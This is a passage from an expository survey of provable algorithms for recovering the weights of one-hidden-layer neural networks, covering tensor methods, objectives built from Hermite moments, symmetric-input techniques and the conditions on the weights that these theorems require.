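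If the input density is unknown, the learner has to estimate the score functions from unlabelled inputs. *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks under General Input Distributions* (2018) gives a consistent estimator, which converges to the true score functions as the sample grows, and combines it with the fourth-order approach of Ge and colleagues. Consistency alone gives no bound on the sample size needed, and Borsoi and colleagues warn that score functions can be very hard to estimate without further assumptions about the inputs.

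## Theorems that recover the weights

Exact moments determine the hidden weights, but a learner has only estimates from a finite sample. A recovery theorem must bound the resulting error and state which networks and inputs it covers. Janzamin and colleagues proved such a theorem in 2015 for inputs with a known, smooth density. Ge and colleagues replaced the tensor decomposition with an objective that gradient descent can minimize, but their result requires Gaussian inputs and positive coefficients. *Learning Two-layer Neural Networks with Symmetric Inputs* (Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues, 2019) gives a method that does not require knowing the input distribution but works only for networks with several outputs.

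### A tensor algorithm for known input densities

Janzamin and colleagues' algorithm decomposes the average of the label times the third score function. They presented it as the first efficient algorithm with a guaranteed error bound for networks with one hidden layer. The main theorem assumes that the input density is known, that a target network with biases produced the labels, and that the network's weight vectors are linearly independent. The activation must be sigmoid-like, rising from one level to another, with a bounded slope and a nonzero average third derivative.

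Let s_max and s_min be the largest and smallest singular values of the weight matrix. For Gaussian inputs, the number of examples that guarantees error ε grows as

(kd³/ε²) · s_max²/s_min⁶,

apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms. The last factor can dominate. For two unit weight vectors it is 1 when they are perpendicular and 12 when they are 60 degrees apart, but about 570,000 when they are 10 degrees apart.

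The proof follows the error from one step of the algorithm to the next. With n examples, the estimated tensor differs from the true one by roughly √(d³/n). Earlier results on tensor power iteration bound the resulting error in the recovered weight vectors. Whitening can multiply the error by 1/s_min for each of the tensor's three indices, or 1/s_min³ in total. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, which would account for the sixth power of s_min. Errors in the weights then cause errors in the estimated biases and output coefficients.

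A second theorem drops the assumption that a network produced the labels. It measures the roughness of the label function f by a number C_f, which is large when f contains strong high-frequency waves. If no input is longer than L, the mean squared error is at most a constant times

L²C_f²(1/√k + δ₁)² + ε²,

where δ₁ is a further approximation term. The paper describes this as a result for arbitrary functions, but f must be smooth enough for the algorithm to work, and the requirement is severe. For labels that are a sum of Gaussian bumps, the total sharpness of the bumps must stay below a polynomial in 1/d, 1/k and ε. Extra hidden units reduce the term 1/√k, but they also shrink the set of functions that the theorem covers.

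### An objective whose minima are the weights

Practitioners usually train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers an objective fastest. It can get stuck at a local minimum, a point that no small change improves, even if much better points exist. The squared error appears to have such bad minima, since gradient descent on it failed to find the target's weights in simulations. Ge and colleagues therefore built a different objective, G, and proved that the target's weights can be recovered from any of its local minima.

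The results assume Gaussian inputs, a single output, no more hidden units than input dimensions, and linearly independent weight vectors. The output coefficients must be positive, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest must stay bounded as the dimension grows. The activation's σ̂₄ must be nonzero, as it is for the ReLU. The main theorem covers the simplest case, of d hidden units with perpendicular weight vectors.

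The learner's variables are d candidate vectors v₁, …, v_d, which may have any length. The objective uses the polynomial

q(v, x) = (v·x)⁴/24 − ‖v‖²(v·x)²/4 + ‖v‖⁴/8.

When v has length 1, this is h₄(v·x)/√24, so the average of y·q(v, x) is σ̂₄/√24 times Σ aᵢ⟨wᵢ,v⟩⁴. The objective also needs the products ⟨wᵢ,v⟩²⟨wᵢ,u⟩² for two candidates v and u. These come from the identity (s + t)⁴ + (s − t)⁴ − 2s⁴ − 2t⁴ = 12s²t². The learner averages y times

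Q(v, u, x) = q(v + u, x) + q(v − u, x) − 2q(v, x) − 2q(u, x),

which gives √6·σ̂₄ Σ aᵢ⟨wᵢ,v⟩²⟨wᵢ,u⟩².

The paper contains a misprint that matters for implementation. The expansion of Q includes the cross term −2(v·x)(u·x)(v·u), which the paper prints with a plus sign where it defines G, but with the correct minus sign in the lemma that derives it. For unit vectors u and v with inner product c, the average of Q is 0 with the minus sign, as it should be for a degree-4 Hermite polynomial, and 4c² with the plus sign. The wrong sign would mix moments of orders 0 and 2 into the objective.

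Averaged over the inputs, the objective is

G = √6|σ̂₄| Σᵢ aᵢ Σ_{j≠l} ⟨wᵢ,vⱼ⟩²⟨wᵢ,v_l⟩² − (μ|σ̂₄|/√24) Σᵢ aᵢ Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ,vⱼ⟩⁴ + λ Σⱼ (‖vⱼ‖² − 1)².

The three sums are an overlap penalty, an alignment reward and a length penalty, and the learner chooses the weights μ and λ. The paper's constants in front of the first two sums are twice as large, which doesn't affect the argument.

The overlap penalty is positive whenever two candidates both have a component along the same hidden vector. With d candidates of length 1 and d perpendicular hidden vectors, it is zero only if each candidate lies along a different hidden vector. The coefficients must be positive because a negative aᵢ would make the penalty decrease when candidates overlap along wᵢ. The length penalty keeps the candidates close to length 1, so that gradient descent can run without constraints.

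### Why unequal coefficients create false minima

If all the coefficients are equal, the overlap penalty has no false minima among unit vectors. Ge and colleagues take this fact from earlier work on tensor decomposition. They found that false minima can appear once the largest coefficient is more than twice the smallest.

Their example has four perpendicular hidden vectors, w₁ to w₄. Let their coefficients be 1, 3, 3 and 3, and place the candidates at v₁ = v₂ = w₁, v₃ = w₂ and v₄ midway between w₃ and w₄. If we count each pair of candidates once and leave out the constant factor, the overlap penalty is 1, because v₁ and v₂ coincide. Turning v₁ by a small angle ε reduces this overlap by about ε², but turning it toward w₂ also creates an overlap with v₃ that adds 3ε². Turning it toward w₃ or w₄ instead adds 1.5ε², because v₄ has half its squared length along each. Every small turn of v₁ or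 v₂ therefore raises the penalty, so the candidates are stuck, although another arrangement has zero penalty. If all four coefficients were 1, turning v₁ toward w₃ would add only 0.5ε², so v₁ could escape.

The alignment reward removes this trap. While v₁ and v₂ stay at w₁, v₄ can move between w₃ and w₄ without changing the overlap penalty. The reward is smallest at the midpoint and grows as v₄ approaches either hidden vector, so a small perturbation sends v₄ to one of them, say w₃. This leaves w₄ unoccupied, so v₁ or v₂ can move toward it until the overlap penalty reaches zero. With the reward alone, all the candidates could settle on the same hidden vector. For the same reason, μ has to be small, or the reward would hold v₁ and v₂ at w₁.

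### What the theorem guarantees

Let r be the ratio of the largest coefficient to the smallest. Theorem 2.3 of Ge and colleagues requires μ to be at most 0.01/r and λ to be at least 100 times the largest coefficient, so the learner needs rough bounds on the coefficients in advance. Under these conditions, the candidates are at a local minimum of G exactly when they are slightly lengthened copies of the hidden vectors, one for each, in any order and with any signs. For the ReLU, the extra length is about one part in a million. When d = 10, there are 2¹⁰ · 10! local minima, or about 3.7 billion. They all have the same value of G, and each gives the correct set of hidden directions.

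Gradient descent can also stall near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the objective still falls in some direction. The theorem guarantees that at every saddle point, the second derivative in some direction is at most −τ₀, where

τ₀ = 0.01 · min(μa_min/(rd), λ)

and a_min is the smallest coefficient. This inequality is reversed in the printed Theorem 2.3, which would allow saddle points that are almost flat. The paper's more general Theorem 5.1 has it the right way round. With this property, stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from fresh examples, comes within ε of a global minimum in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

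The guarantee is weak in practice. With d = 100, all coefficients equal to 1 and μ = 0.01, τ₀ is only 10⁻⁶, whereas the second derivative of the length penalty is at least 800. Gradient descent must take small steps when the objective curves so sharply in one direction, so it escapes slowly from a nearly flat saddle point. These are worst-case numbers from the proof, and actual runs may be much faster.

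The proof examines one candidate at a time. Choose coordinates in which the hidden vectors are the axes, and let t₁, …, t_d be the coordinates of the candidate v. If the other candidates stay fixed, G is a constant plus

Σ αᵢtᵢ² − Σ βᵢtᵢ⁴ + λ(‖v‖² − 1)²,

where αᵢ is large if other candidates already occupy wᵢ, and βᵢ is proportional to μaᵢ. Suppose that v is at a local minimum and that t₁ and t₂ are both nonzero. Since the gradient is zero, 2αᵢ + 4λ(‖v‖² − 1) equals 4βᵢtᵢ² for i = 1 and i = 2. Now rotate v slightly in the plane of the first two axes. Substituting these equations, we find that the second derivative in that direction is

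−8(β₁ + β₂) t₁²t₂²/(t₁² + t₂²).

The second derivative is negative, so v was not at a local minimum. At a local minimum, then, every candidate must lie along a single hidden vector. Without the alignment reward, β₁ and β₂ would be zero and so would the second derivative, which is why v₄ could move freely in the example.

Finally, no two candidates can share a hidden vector at a local minimum. If two did, too few candidates would remain to cover the other hidden vectors. Turning one of the pair toward an uncovered vector would then lower the objective, because μ is small enough that the overlap penalty would fall by more than the alignment reward.

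### Finite samples and output coefficients

A learner can only estimate G from a sample. By Theorem 2.7, a number of examples polynomial in d and 1/ε is enough for the sampled objective to have nearly the same minima as G. More precisely, with high probability, if the sampled gradient at a point is at most ε/2 and no second derivative there is below −τ₀/2, then each coordinate of the point differs from that of a true set of weights by at most a constant times ε/(|σ̂₄|a_min).

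The proof shows that the first and second derivatives of the sampled objective are close to those of G simultaneously at all candidates of length at most 2. The objective contains fourth powers of Gaussian inputs, so a few extreme examples could distort the averages, and the proof bounds their influence separately. For candidates longer than 2, a separate argument shows that the length penalty makes the gradient too large for them to be minima. Ge and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible polynomial, and their simulations needed batches of 262,144 examples for G, compared with 256 for the squared error.

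The output coefficients are not variables of G, so the learner estimates them afterwards. For the ReLU, the average of yx is half the sum of the vectors aᵢwᵢ. When the weight vectors are perpendicular, the average of 2y(wᵢ·x) is therefore aᵢ. The learner computes this average using each recovered vector in place of wᵢ and flips the vector if the result is negative.

### Weight vectors that are not perpendicular

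If the hidden vectors are not perpendicular, the overlap penalty is no longer zero when the candidates equal them. It is zero when each candidate is perpendicular to all the hidden vectors except one. Ge and colleagues keep the overlap penalty and the alignment reward, but change the length penalty to

λ Σⱼ (Σᵢ aᵢ⟨wᵢ,vⱼ⟩² − 1)².

The paper's definition mistakenly includes an extra square, but its proof uses the form given here. The inner sum comes from the second-order Hermite moment, so the activation must also satisfy σ̂₂ ≠ 0, as the ReLU does. Because the penalty squares an average, the learner estimates it by multiplying values from two independent examples.

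For w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with both coefficients equal to 1, the new objective has a minimum very close to v₁ = (1, −0.75) and v₂ = (0, 1.25). The inner products of v₁ with w₁ and w₂ are 1 and 0, and those of v₂ are 0 and 1. To recover the weights, the learner forms a matrix with rows v₁ and v₂, inverts it and transposes the inverse. The rows of the result are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). With unequal coefficients, the rows would be √aᵢwᵢ.

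The proof relies on the same whitening that precedes tensor power iteration, but the learner never has to compute the whitening matrix. Whitening makes the vectors √aᵢwᵢ perpendicular and turns the new objective into G with coefficients 1/aᵢ. Local minima remain local minima under an invertible linear change of coordinates, so the theorem for perpendicular weights applies.

The change of coordinates does magnify errors. According to Theorem A.4, if the gradient is at most ε, the error in the matrix of recovered vectors is at most a constant times

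ε · a_max · √(kd) · √κ(M)/|σ̂₄|,

where a_max is the largest coefficient and κ(M) is the condition number of M = Σ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ. When the coefficients are equal, √κ(M) is the condition number of the weight matrix itself, so the bound is 11.4 times larger for two vectors 10 degrees apart than for two perpendicular ones. The guaranteed downward curvature at saddle points also shrinks, in proportion to the smallest eigenvalue of M.

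If there are fewer hidden units than dimensions, the objective does not depend on the parts of the candidates outside the span of the weights. Adding a small penalty on the candidates' total squared length removes those parts. These extensions concern exact averages, whereas the paper states its finite-sample theorem only for perpendicular weights.

### Symmetric inputs and several outputs

Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues study a network with several outputs,

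y = Aσ(Wx) + ξ,

where the label y is a vector, the rows of W are the weight vectors and σ is the ReLU. Each output is a different weighted sum of the same k hidden units, with its coefficients in a row of the matrix A. There must be at least as many outputs as hidden units, and no more hidden units than input dimensions. The coefficients in A may have either sign. The input distribution can be any symmetric one, in which x and −x are equally likely, and the learner need not know it.

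Symmetry is useful because σ(t) − σ(−t) = t. If we pair each input x with −x, the contributions of a hidden unit to the average of σ(w·x)x add up to (w·x)x, in which the ReLU no longer appears. The average of σ(w·x)x is therefore half of E[xxᵀ]w. If the target were a single unit, the learner could solve for its weight vector directly:

w = 2 E[xxᵀ]⁻¹ E[yx].

With more hidden units, this formula would return only a weighted sum of their weight vectors. To separate the units, the learner combines the outputs using a vector u. The combination u·y equals g(x) = Σ cᵢσ(wᵢ·x) plus noise, where the coefficients cᵢ are the entries of Aᵀu. If only one coefficient is nonzero, the combination contains a single hidden unit, which the paper calls a pure neuron. When A is square and invertible, exactly k vectors u isolate a unit in this way, apart from changes of length and sign.

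The learner needs a test for purity that uses only averages of the data. A single ReLU unit without a bias is never active at both x and −x, so for a pure neuron the product g(x)g(−x) is always zero. The data need not contain both x and −x, because symmetry lets the learner calculate the average of this product indirectly. The difference g(x) − g(−x) is a linear function of x, which equals 2q·x for q = E[xxᵀ]⁻¹E[g(x)x]. When there is no noise, it follows that

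2E[g(x)(q·x)xxᵀ] − E[g(x)²xxᵀ] = −E[g(x)g(−x)xxᵀ].

Every average on the left can be estimated from examples. The factor xxᵀ makes the result a matrix instead of a single number. Without it, the contributions of different pairs of hidden units could cancel, and a mixture of units could be mistaken for a single one.

Setting this matrix to zero gives quadratic equations in u, which are hard to solve in general. The learner instead treats each product of two entries of u as a separate unknown, which makes the equations linear. For example, suppose the outputs are y₁ = σ(w₁·x) + σ(w₂·x) and y₂ = σ(w₁·x) − σ(w₂·x). Then c₁ = u₁ + u₂ and c₂ = u₁ − u₂, so the test requires c₁c₂ = u₁² − u₂² = 0. Replacing uuᵀ with a symmetric matrix U turns this into the linear equation U₁₁ = U₂₂. The solutions are the matrices with rows (p, q) and (q, p), and almost all of these have eigenvectors along (1, 1) and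 (1, −1). These are the pure directions, since y₁ + y₂ = 2σ(w₁·x) and y₁ − y₂ = 2σ(w₂·x).

In general, the solutions of the linear system are the linear combinations of the k matrices zᵢzᵢᵀ, where the zᵢ are the pure directions. To recover these directions, the learner picks two solutions X and Y at random and computes the eigenvectors of XY⁻¹, as in the simultaneous diagonalization of a fourth-order tensor. A ReLU's output is never negative, so zᵢ has the right sign if the average of zᵢ·y is positive. The learner then uses the single-unit formula to find each weight vector and inverts the matrix of pure directions to find A. If there are more outputs than hidden units, the learner first projects y onto the k-dimensional space spanned by the columns of A.

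This is a method of moments without Hermite polynomials. It averages products of at most four entries of x and y. Two of those entries may be labels, whereas a Hermite moment contains the label only once. Hermite polynomials isolate a tensor order only when the inputs are Gaussian. This method instead uses the symmetry of the inputs to remove the nonlinearity, an argument that depends on the special form of the ReLU and the absence of biases. It also needs several outputs because it works by combining them.

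### The distinguishing matrix

The test can separate hidden units only if the inputs do. For each pair of hidden units i and j, define the matrix

Nᵢⱼ = E[(wᵢ·x)(wⱼ·x)xxᵀ, counting only inputs where wᵢ·x and wⱼ·x have opposite signs].

The test matrix for a combination with coefficients cᵢ is the sum of cᵢcⱼNᵢⱼ over all pairs. Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues write each Nᵢⱼ as a column of d² numbers and call the matrix of all k(k − 1)/2 columns the distinguishing matrix. If its columns are linearly independent, the test matrix is zero only when every product cᵢcⱼ is zero, so at most one coefficient is nonzero. If two hidden units have the same sign on every input, the column for that pair is zero and any mixture of them passes the test.

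For Gaussian inputs the paper gives an exact formula. If wᵢ and wⱼ are unit vectors at an angle φ, measured in radians, then

πNᵢⱼ = (φ cos φ − sin φ)I + φ(wᵢwⱼᵀ + wⱼwᵢᵀ) − sin φ(wᵢwᵢᵀ + wⱼwⱼᵀ).

In directions perpendicular to both weight vectors, only the first term matters. It contributes −0.318 to Nᵢⱼ when the weight vectors are perpendicular, but only −0.00056 when they are 10 degrees apart. Nearly parallel units thus produce a very weak signal, because few inputs fall on the positive side of one and the negative side of the other.

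With exact moments and no noise, the algorithm recovers a network that computes the same function as the target if A, W, E[xxᵀ] and the distinguishing matrix all have full rank. Noise adds a multiple of E[xxᵀ] to the test matrix. If the noise is independent of the input, a correction cancels this term, but the distinguishing matrix must then have full rank even with E[xxᵀ] added as another column.

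The finite-sample theorem assumes that the inputs, the noise and A are bounded, and that the smallest singular values of A, E[xxᵀ] and the enlarged distinguishing matrix are not too close to zero. Polynomially many examples then guarantee an error of at most ε at every allowed input, which is stronger than a bound on the average error. Gaussian inputs are unbounded, but the paper notes that the proof also works for inputs with sufficiently light tails.

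The polynomial is very large. For inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, and whose length is therefore √d, the bound on the number of examples needed to estimate the linear system grows at least as d¹³k³ if the size of A stays fixed. In simulations, a few times as many examples as parameters were enough.

It is hard to check in advance whether a given problem meets the condition on the distinguishing matrix. The paper therefore uses smoothed analysis, which shows that a small random change to a worst-case instance makes it meet the condition with high probability. For Gaussian inputs and at most d/5 hidden units, adding a little Gaussian noise to the weights keeps the smallest singular value of the enlarged matrix away from zero. The lower bound on this value shrinks only polynomially as the dimension grows or the noise gets smaller. The proof shows that each column keeps some distance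 from the span of the others. The limit d/5 comes from counting dimensions, because the span of the other columns must leave enough dimensions for the random part of the remaining column.

Other symmetric inputs need a different perturbation, since noise in the weights cannot help in cases such as when every input is zero. With probability λ, the perturbed distribution replaces the original input with a draw from a Gaussian with a random covariance matrix. The guarantee then holds for at most d/7 hidden units and weights that are already well spread. The theorem does not show that the original inputs would have been enough on their own, because even if λ is 0.01, the Gaussian inputs may supply all the information that separates the hidden units.

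### The three results side by side

The table gives the conditions under which each method recovers the weights from exact averages.

| | Janzamin and colleagues | Ge and colleagues | Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Known, smooth density | Gaussian | Any symmetric distribution |
| Outputs | One | One | At least k |
| Activation | Sigmoid-like, with nonzero average third derivative | σ̂₄ ≠ 0, and σ̂₂ ≠ 0 unless the weights are perpendicular | ReLU |
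| Hidden units | At most d in the basic version | At most d | At most d |
| Condition on the weights | Linearly independent | Linearly independent, with positive coefficients of bounded ratio | W, A and the distinguishing matrix have full rank |
| What the learner recovers | Weights, biases and output coefficients | Weights and output coefficients | W and A, up to reordering and rescaling |

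## Why the theorems need the weights to be spread out

The recovery theorems exclude networks whose weight vectors are too close to linearly dependent, because sampling error can then make two hidden units impossible to tell apart. Papers state the requirement in several ways, and a network can meet one version while badly violating another.

### Four conditions on the weights

Exact orthogonality means every two weight vectors are perpendicular. Near-orthogonality allows each pair a small inner product, at most δ in absolute value. Linear independence with a bounded condition number constrains the whole set, keeping each vector away from the span of the others. A minimum angle only requires the lines through any two vectors to meet at an angle of at least some θ. The vectors w and −w count as parallel here because their even tensor powers are equal.

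Perpendicular vectors satisfy the other three conditions. A bound on the condition number implies a minimum angle, because no pair of vectors can have a larger condition number than the full set. If the full set's condition number is at most 20, the lines through any two of the vectors are at least 5.7 degrees apart. A minimum angle does not bound the condition number, however. Three vectors at 120 degrees to each other in the plane lie on lines 60 degrees apart, but they add up to zero, so their condition number is infinite.

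Near-orthogonality does not guarantee linear independence either. In 100 dimensions, 101 unit vectors can be arranged so that every two have an inner product of −0.01. Each pair is within 0.6 degrees of perpendicular, but the small inner products add up, so the sum of all the vectors has squared length 101 − 101·100·0.01 = 0 and the vectors are dependent. This cannot happen with k unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most δ in absolute value if (k − 1)δ is less than 1, because their smallest singular value is then at least √(1 − (k − 1)δ). With δ = 0.01, for example, any 51 such vectors have a smallest singular value of at least √0.5, or about 0.71.

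Vectors can be well-conditioned without being nearly orthogonal. For example, if every pair among 100 unit vectors has an inner product of 0.5, their smallest singular value is still 0.71.

| Weight vectors | Largest inner product, ignoring sign | Smallest angle between lines | Smallest singular value | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any perpendicular set | 0 | 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 100 vectors, all inner products 0.5 | 0.5 | 60° | 0.71 | 10 |
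| 2 vectors 0.1 radians apart | 0.995 | 5.7° | 0.071 | 20 |
| 3 vectors at 120° in the plane | 0.5 | 60° | 0 | infinite |
| 101 vectors, all inner products −0.01 | 0.01 | 89.4° | 0 | infinite |

The recovery theorems for networks with a single output need the weight vectors to be exactly orthogonal or linearly independent. A minimum angle between the vectors is enough only for much weaker conclusions.

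### The cost of two close vectors

The matrix formed by two unit vectors at an angle θ has singular values √(1 ± cos θ). At θ = 0.1 radians these are 1.412 and 0.0707, so the condition number is about 20. For small angles the condition number is close to 2/θ, so halving the angle roughly doubles it.

Whitening is the step that makes the hidden directions perpendicular. If w₁ and w₂ are 5.7 degrees apart and both output coefficients are 1, the second-order tensor M = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ has eigenvalue 1.995 in the direction midway between the vectors and 0.005 in the direction of their difference. Whitening divides the components along these directions by the square roots of the eigenvalues, so it stretches the difference direction by a factor of 1/0.0707, or about 14, and the two vectors become perpendicular.

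Whitening acts on each of the four indices of a fourth-order tensor, so a sampling error that lies entirely along the difference direction grows by a factor of 14.1⁴, or about 40,000. To keep the error below 0.1 in the whitened tensor, whose terms have size 1, the learner must estimate the original tensor to within 2.5 millionths in that direction. An accuracy of 0.1 would be enough for perpendicular weights. Since sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, the close pair could require 1.6 billion times as many examples as perpendicular weights.

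The whitening matrix is also an estimate. An error of 0.001 in M can change the small eigenvalue from 0.005 to 0.004, which makes the stretch 12 percent too large. An error of 0.005 can remove the second direction, and the learner would find only one hidden unit. Undoing the whitening at the end shrinks errors along the difference direction by the same factor of 14, but this helps only if the decomposition has separated the two vectors.

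In the proof of Ge and colleagues, the same change of coordinates multiplies the gradient by up to one over the square root of M's smallest eigenvalue, and changing back multiplies the error by up to the square root of its largest. The two factors combine to give the √κ(M) in their Theorem A.4. The inverse singular value enters only once because the theorem assumes a given error in the gradient and does not cover how many examples are needed to achieve it.

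The weights need to be spread out because the goal is to recover them. A learner that only has to predict could merge two units with similar weights and lose little accuracy.

### When random weights qualify

Suppose we draw each weight vector independently and uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions. The inner product of two such vectors has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. In 100 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.1, and among the 4,950 pairs formed by 100 vectors, the largest inner product is typically about 0.37. In *Efficient identification of wide shallow neural networks with biases*, Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2025) use a general bound. If the number of vectors k is far below d², then with high probability no pair has a squared inner product above a constant times log(k)/d.

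When k and d are both large, the smallest singular value is about 1 − √(k/d) and the largest is about 1 + √(k/d). With k = d/4 these are 0.5 and 1.5, so the condition number is 3. With k = 0.81d they are 0.1 and 1.9, so the condition number is 19. At k = d the formula gives zero for the smallest singular value, but in 100 dimensions the actual value is typically about 0.005, so the condition number is in the hundreds. A typical pair of vectors is equally close to perpendicular in all three cases.

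The distance from one vector to the span of the others explains the difference. A random unit vector in 100 dimensions has on average 24 percent of its squared length inside the span of 24 others, so its distance from that span is about √0.76 = 0.87. With 99 others, the share is 99 percent and the distance only about 0.1. The smallest singular value can't exceed the smallest of these distances. *Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2013) calls this smallest distance the leave-one-out distance and uses it in place of the smallest singular value, which is harder to analyse directly.

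The sample size in Janzamin and colleagues' theorem contains the factor s_max²/s_min⁶. For random weights, this factor is about 144 when k = d/4 and 3.6 million when k = 0.81d, and it exceeds 10¹⁴ when k = d = 100. Random weights therefore suit these theorems only when the network has noticeably fewer hidden units than input dimensions.

### More hidden units than dimensions

When k exceeds d, the weight vectors must be linearly dependent, but their tensor powers can still be independent because they lie in a higher-dimensional space. For example, symmetric 100 × 100 matrices form a space of dimension 5,050. If we draw 200 random weight vectors in 100 dimensions, the 200 matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ behave roughly like random vectors in that space, and the matrix with their flattened entries as columns has a smallest singular value of about 0.8.

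*Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, by Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan, uses this to prove a learning guarantee. It assumes Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels, and hidden ReLU units with biases. The weights and biases must be at most B in absolute value, and the output coefficients must be between 1/B and B in absolute value.

The first theorem covers linearly independent weights. The algorithm recovers every weight vector, bias and coefficient to within ε, with the correct signs, using a number of examples polynomial in k, d, B, 1/ε and the inverse of the smallest singular value of the weight matrix. The biases must stay below a constant times √log(1/(εkdB)) in absolute value. Units with larger biases are almost linear or almost always zero, so the data contain too little information to separate several of them. This doesn't harm prediction,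 because the algorithm approximates all of them together by one linear function, which adds two ReLUs through the identity t = σ(t) − σ(−t).

The second theorem only requires the ℓth tensor powers of the weights to be linearly independent, for some fixed ℓ. The algorithm then decomposes the Hermite moments of orders 2ℓ + 1 and 2ℓ + 2. If Gaussian noise has perturbed the weights, the number of hidden units can be up to 99 percent of the dimension of the space of symmetric order-ℓ tensors. In 100 dimensions, the maximum numbers of hidden units are as follows:

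| ℓ | Hidden units allowed | Orders decomposed | Entries in the larger tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 3 and 4 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | about 5,000 | 5 and 6 | 10¹² |
| 3 | about 170,000 | 7 and 8 | 10¹⁶ |

Even for ℓ = 2, the proof needs at least 10¹² examples when d = 100, so the gain in width is mainly of theoretical interest.

If the weight vectors are linearly dependent, their signs may be impossible to recover. Awasthi and colleagues prove that for any such set of vectors, some choice of output coefficients allows certain vectors to change sign without changing the network's output. The learner can still predict the output without determining the signs. For each recovered direction, it includes both σ(w·x + b) and σ(−w·x − b) as features and fits their coefficients by least squares.

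A still weaker condition is enough in principle. If no two weight vectors are parallel and no coefficient is zero, the network's exact function determines its coefficients, and determines its weights and biases up to sign. The proof uses the Kruskal rank, the largest number r such that every r vectors in the set are linearly independent. This rank is at least 2 when no two vectors are parallel, and each further tensor power raises it by at least one until it reaches k, the number of vectors. High enough tensor powers of the weight vectors are therefore always linearly independent.

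The necessary power can be very high. Symmetric tensors of order ℓ in the plane form a space of dimension ℓ + 1, so ten different directions have linearly independent powers only from the ninth power on. The algorithm would then have to estimate moments of orders 19 and 20. Awasthi and colleagues therefore warn that identifiability does not necessarily imply any bound on the number of examples. Their condition also excludes two units that share a direction but have different biases, because the units merge into a single rank-one term in each Hermite moment even though they compute different functions.

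For tensors in general, too, a unique decomposition doesn't guarantee an efficient way to compute it. Vijayaraghavan describes a theorem of Kruskal that guarantees a unique decomposition of a third-order tensor up to rank 3d/2 − 1, or 149 in 100 dimensions, but the proof doesn't give an algorithm for finding it. Almost all third-order tensors have unique decompositions even when the rank is a small multiple of d². Bhaskara and colleagues point out that algorithms that need the exact tensor are no use for learning, because estimating the tensor accurately enough would take too many examples. Learning depends on the condition number of the tensor powers, which independence alone does not bound.

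### Wide networks with random weights

Fornasier and colleagues avoid high-order tensors by assuming more about the network and the learner's access to it. They study

f(x) = g(w₁·x + b₁) + … + g(wₖ·x + bₖ),

in which every output coefficient is 1. The weight vectors are independent, uniform draws from the unit sphere. The width must satisfy k ≥ d and C·k·log²k ≤ d² for some constant C, and d must be sufficiently large. The learner knows k and the activation g, and can ask for the network's exact output at any input it chooses.

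The activation must have three continuous, bounded derivatives, which excludes the ReLU. Its first derivative must keep one sign and its second must be strictly monotonic over the range of allowed biases. This limits the biases to about 0.6 in absolute value for tanh and about 1.5 for the logistic sigmoid. The network's second derivatives must also carry enough information about every hidden unit.

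The matrix of second derivatives at an input x is Σ g″(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)wᵢwᵢᵀ. Only the multipliers g″(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) depend on x, so the learner can find the space spanned by the k matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ by computing second derivatives at many random inputs. It then looks for unit vectors u whose matrix uuᵀ lies in that space, by adjusting u to lengthen the projection of uuᵀ onto it. Each successful run ends at some wᵢ or −wᵢ. The learner repeats this from random starting points until it has k different directions, then uses third derivatives to find the signs and gradient descent to refine the biases.

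The method fails once k exceeds roughly d²/2, because the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ then span all symmetric matrices. Every u passes the test, so the search cannot distinguish the weight vectors from other vectors. When d = 2, this happens with only three weight vectors.

The theorem guarantees that the returned weights are accurate, but it gives a polynomial running time only when k is proportional to d. For wider networks, the search can also stop at false maxima, and the proof doesn't bound how many starting points the learner needs. Fornasier and colleagues cite evidence that the problem becomes computationally hard between d^(3/2) and d² hidden units, but their experiments succeeded in this range. With 50 inputs and 1,000 tanh units, the method found all the weights and biases in each of ten runs, taking less than five minutes per run. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent failed at that size, even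 with 50 minutes and several learning rates.

The proof also requires far more precision than the experiments used. With its unknown constants set to 1, it requires derivatives accurate to about 10⁻¹⁴ for this network, whereas the experiments used finite differences with a step of 0.01. The paper argues that random examples with bounded noise could replace the exact queries, with a penalty that depends on the input distribution.

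This theorem depends on the weights being random, even in how it treats biases. The paper keeps the biases separate from the weights because the common trick of adding a constant coordinate to the input and storing each bias as an extra weight can bring the weight vectors closer together. For example, two perpendicular unit weight vectors with biases of 1 would become (w₁, 1) and (w₂, 1), which are only 60 degrees apart.

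### The argument from small perturbations

*Smoothed Analysis of Discrete Tensor Decomposition and Assemblies of Neurons* (2018) sorts the usual assumptions about tensor components into two groups. In the first, the components are drawn entirely at random, as Fornasier and colleagues assume. In the second, called smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the components and random noise then perturbs them. Smoothed analysis is more convincing because it allows the weights to have almost any structure.

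Defenders of smoothed analysis argue that the bad cases are coincidences. According to *Smoothed Analysis in Unsupervised Learning via Decoupling* (2018), hard instances in this field are often degenerate configurations arranged by an adversary, and changing the amount of noise moves the analysis between the worst case and the average case. If every set of 100 weight vectors in 100 dimensions is linearly independent, the worst-case rule for Kruskal ranks guarantees independent squares for only 199 vectors. Bhaskara and colleagues show that after a random perturbation, the corresponding number for products of two separately perturbed vectors is 5,000.

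They also require a very small probability of failure, because the weights are perturbed only once and a learner can't redraw them if the result is a bad case. In simpler proofs, a smaller failure probability means a smaller guaranteed singular value, and hence a longer running time. In their proof, the bound on the singular value does not depend on the failure probability, which shrinks exponentially in a power of the dimension.

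A guarantee that is polynomial in the size of the noise can still be very poor. Adding independent noise of length 0.01 to each of two identical weight vectors leaves them about 0.8 degrees apart, with a condition number of 141. Whitening a fourth-order tensor can then magnify errors 100 million times. The general bound of Bhaskara and colleagues is weaker still, guaranteeing only that the smallest singular value is at least 10⁻²⁷ for products of two vectors in 100 dimensions and noise of length 0.1.

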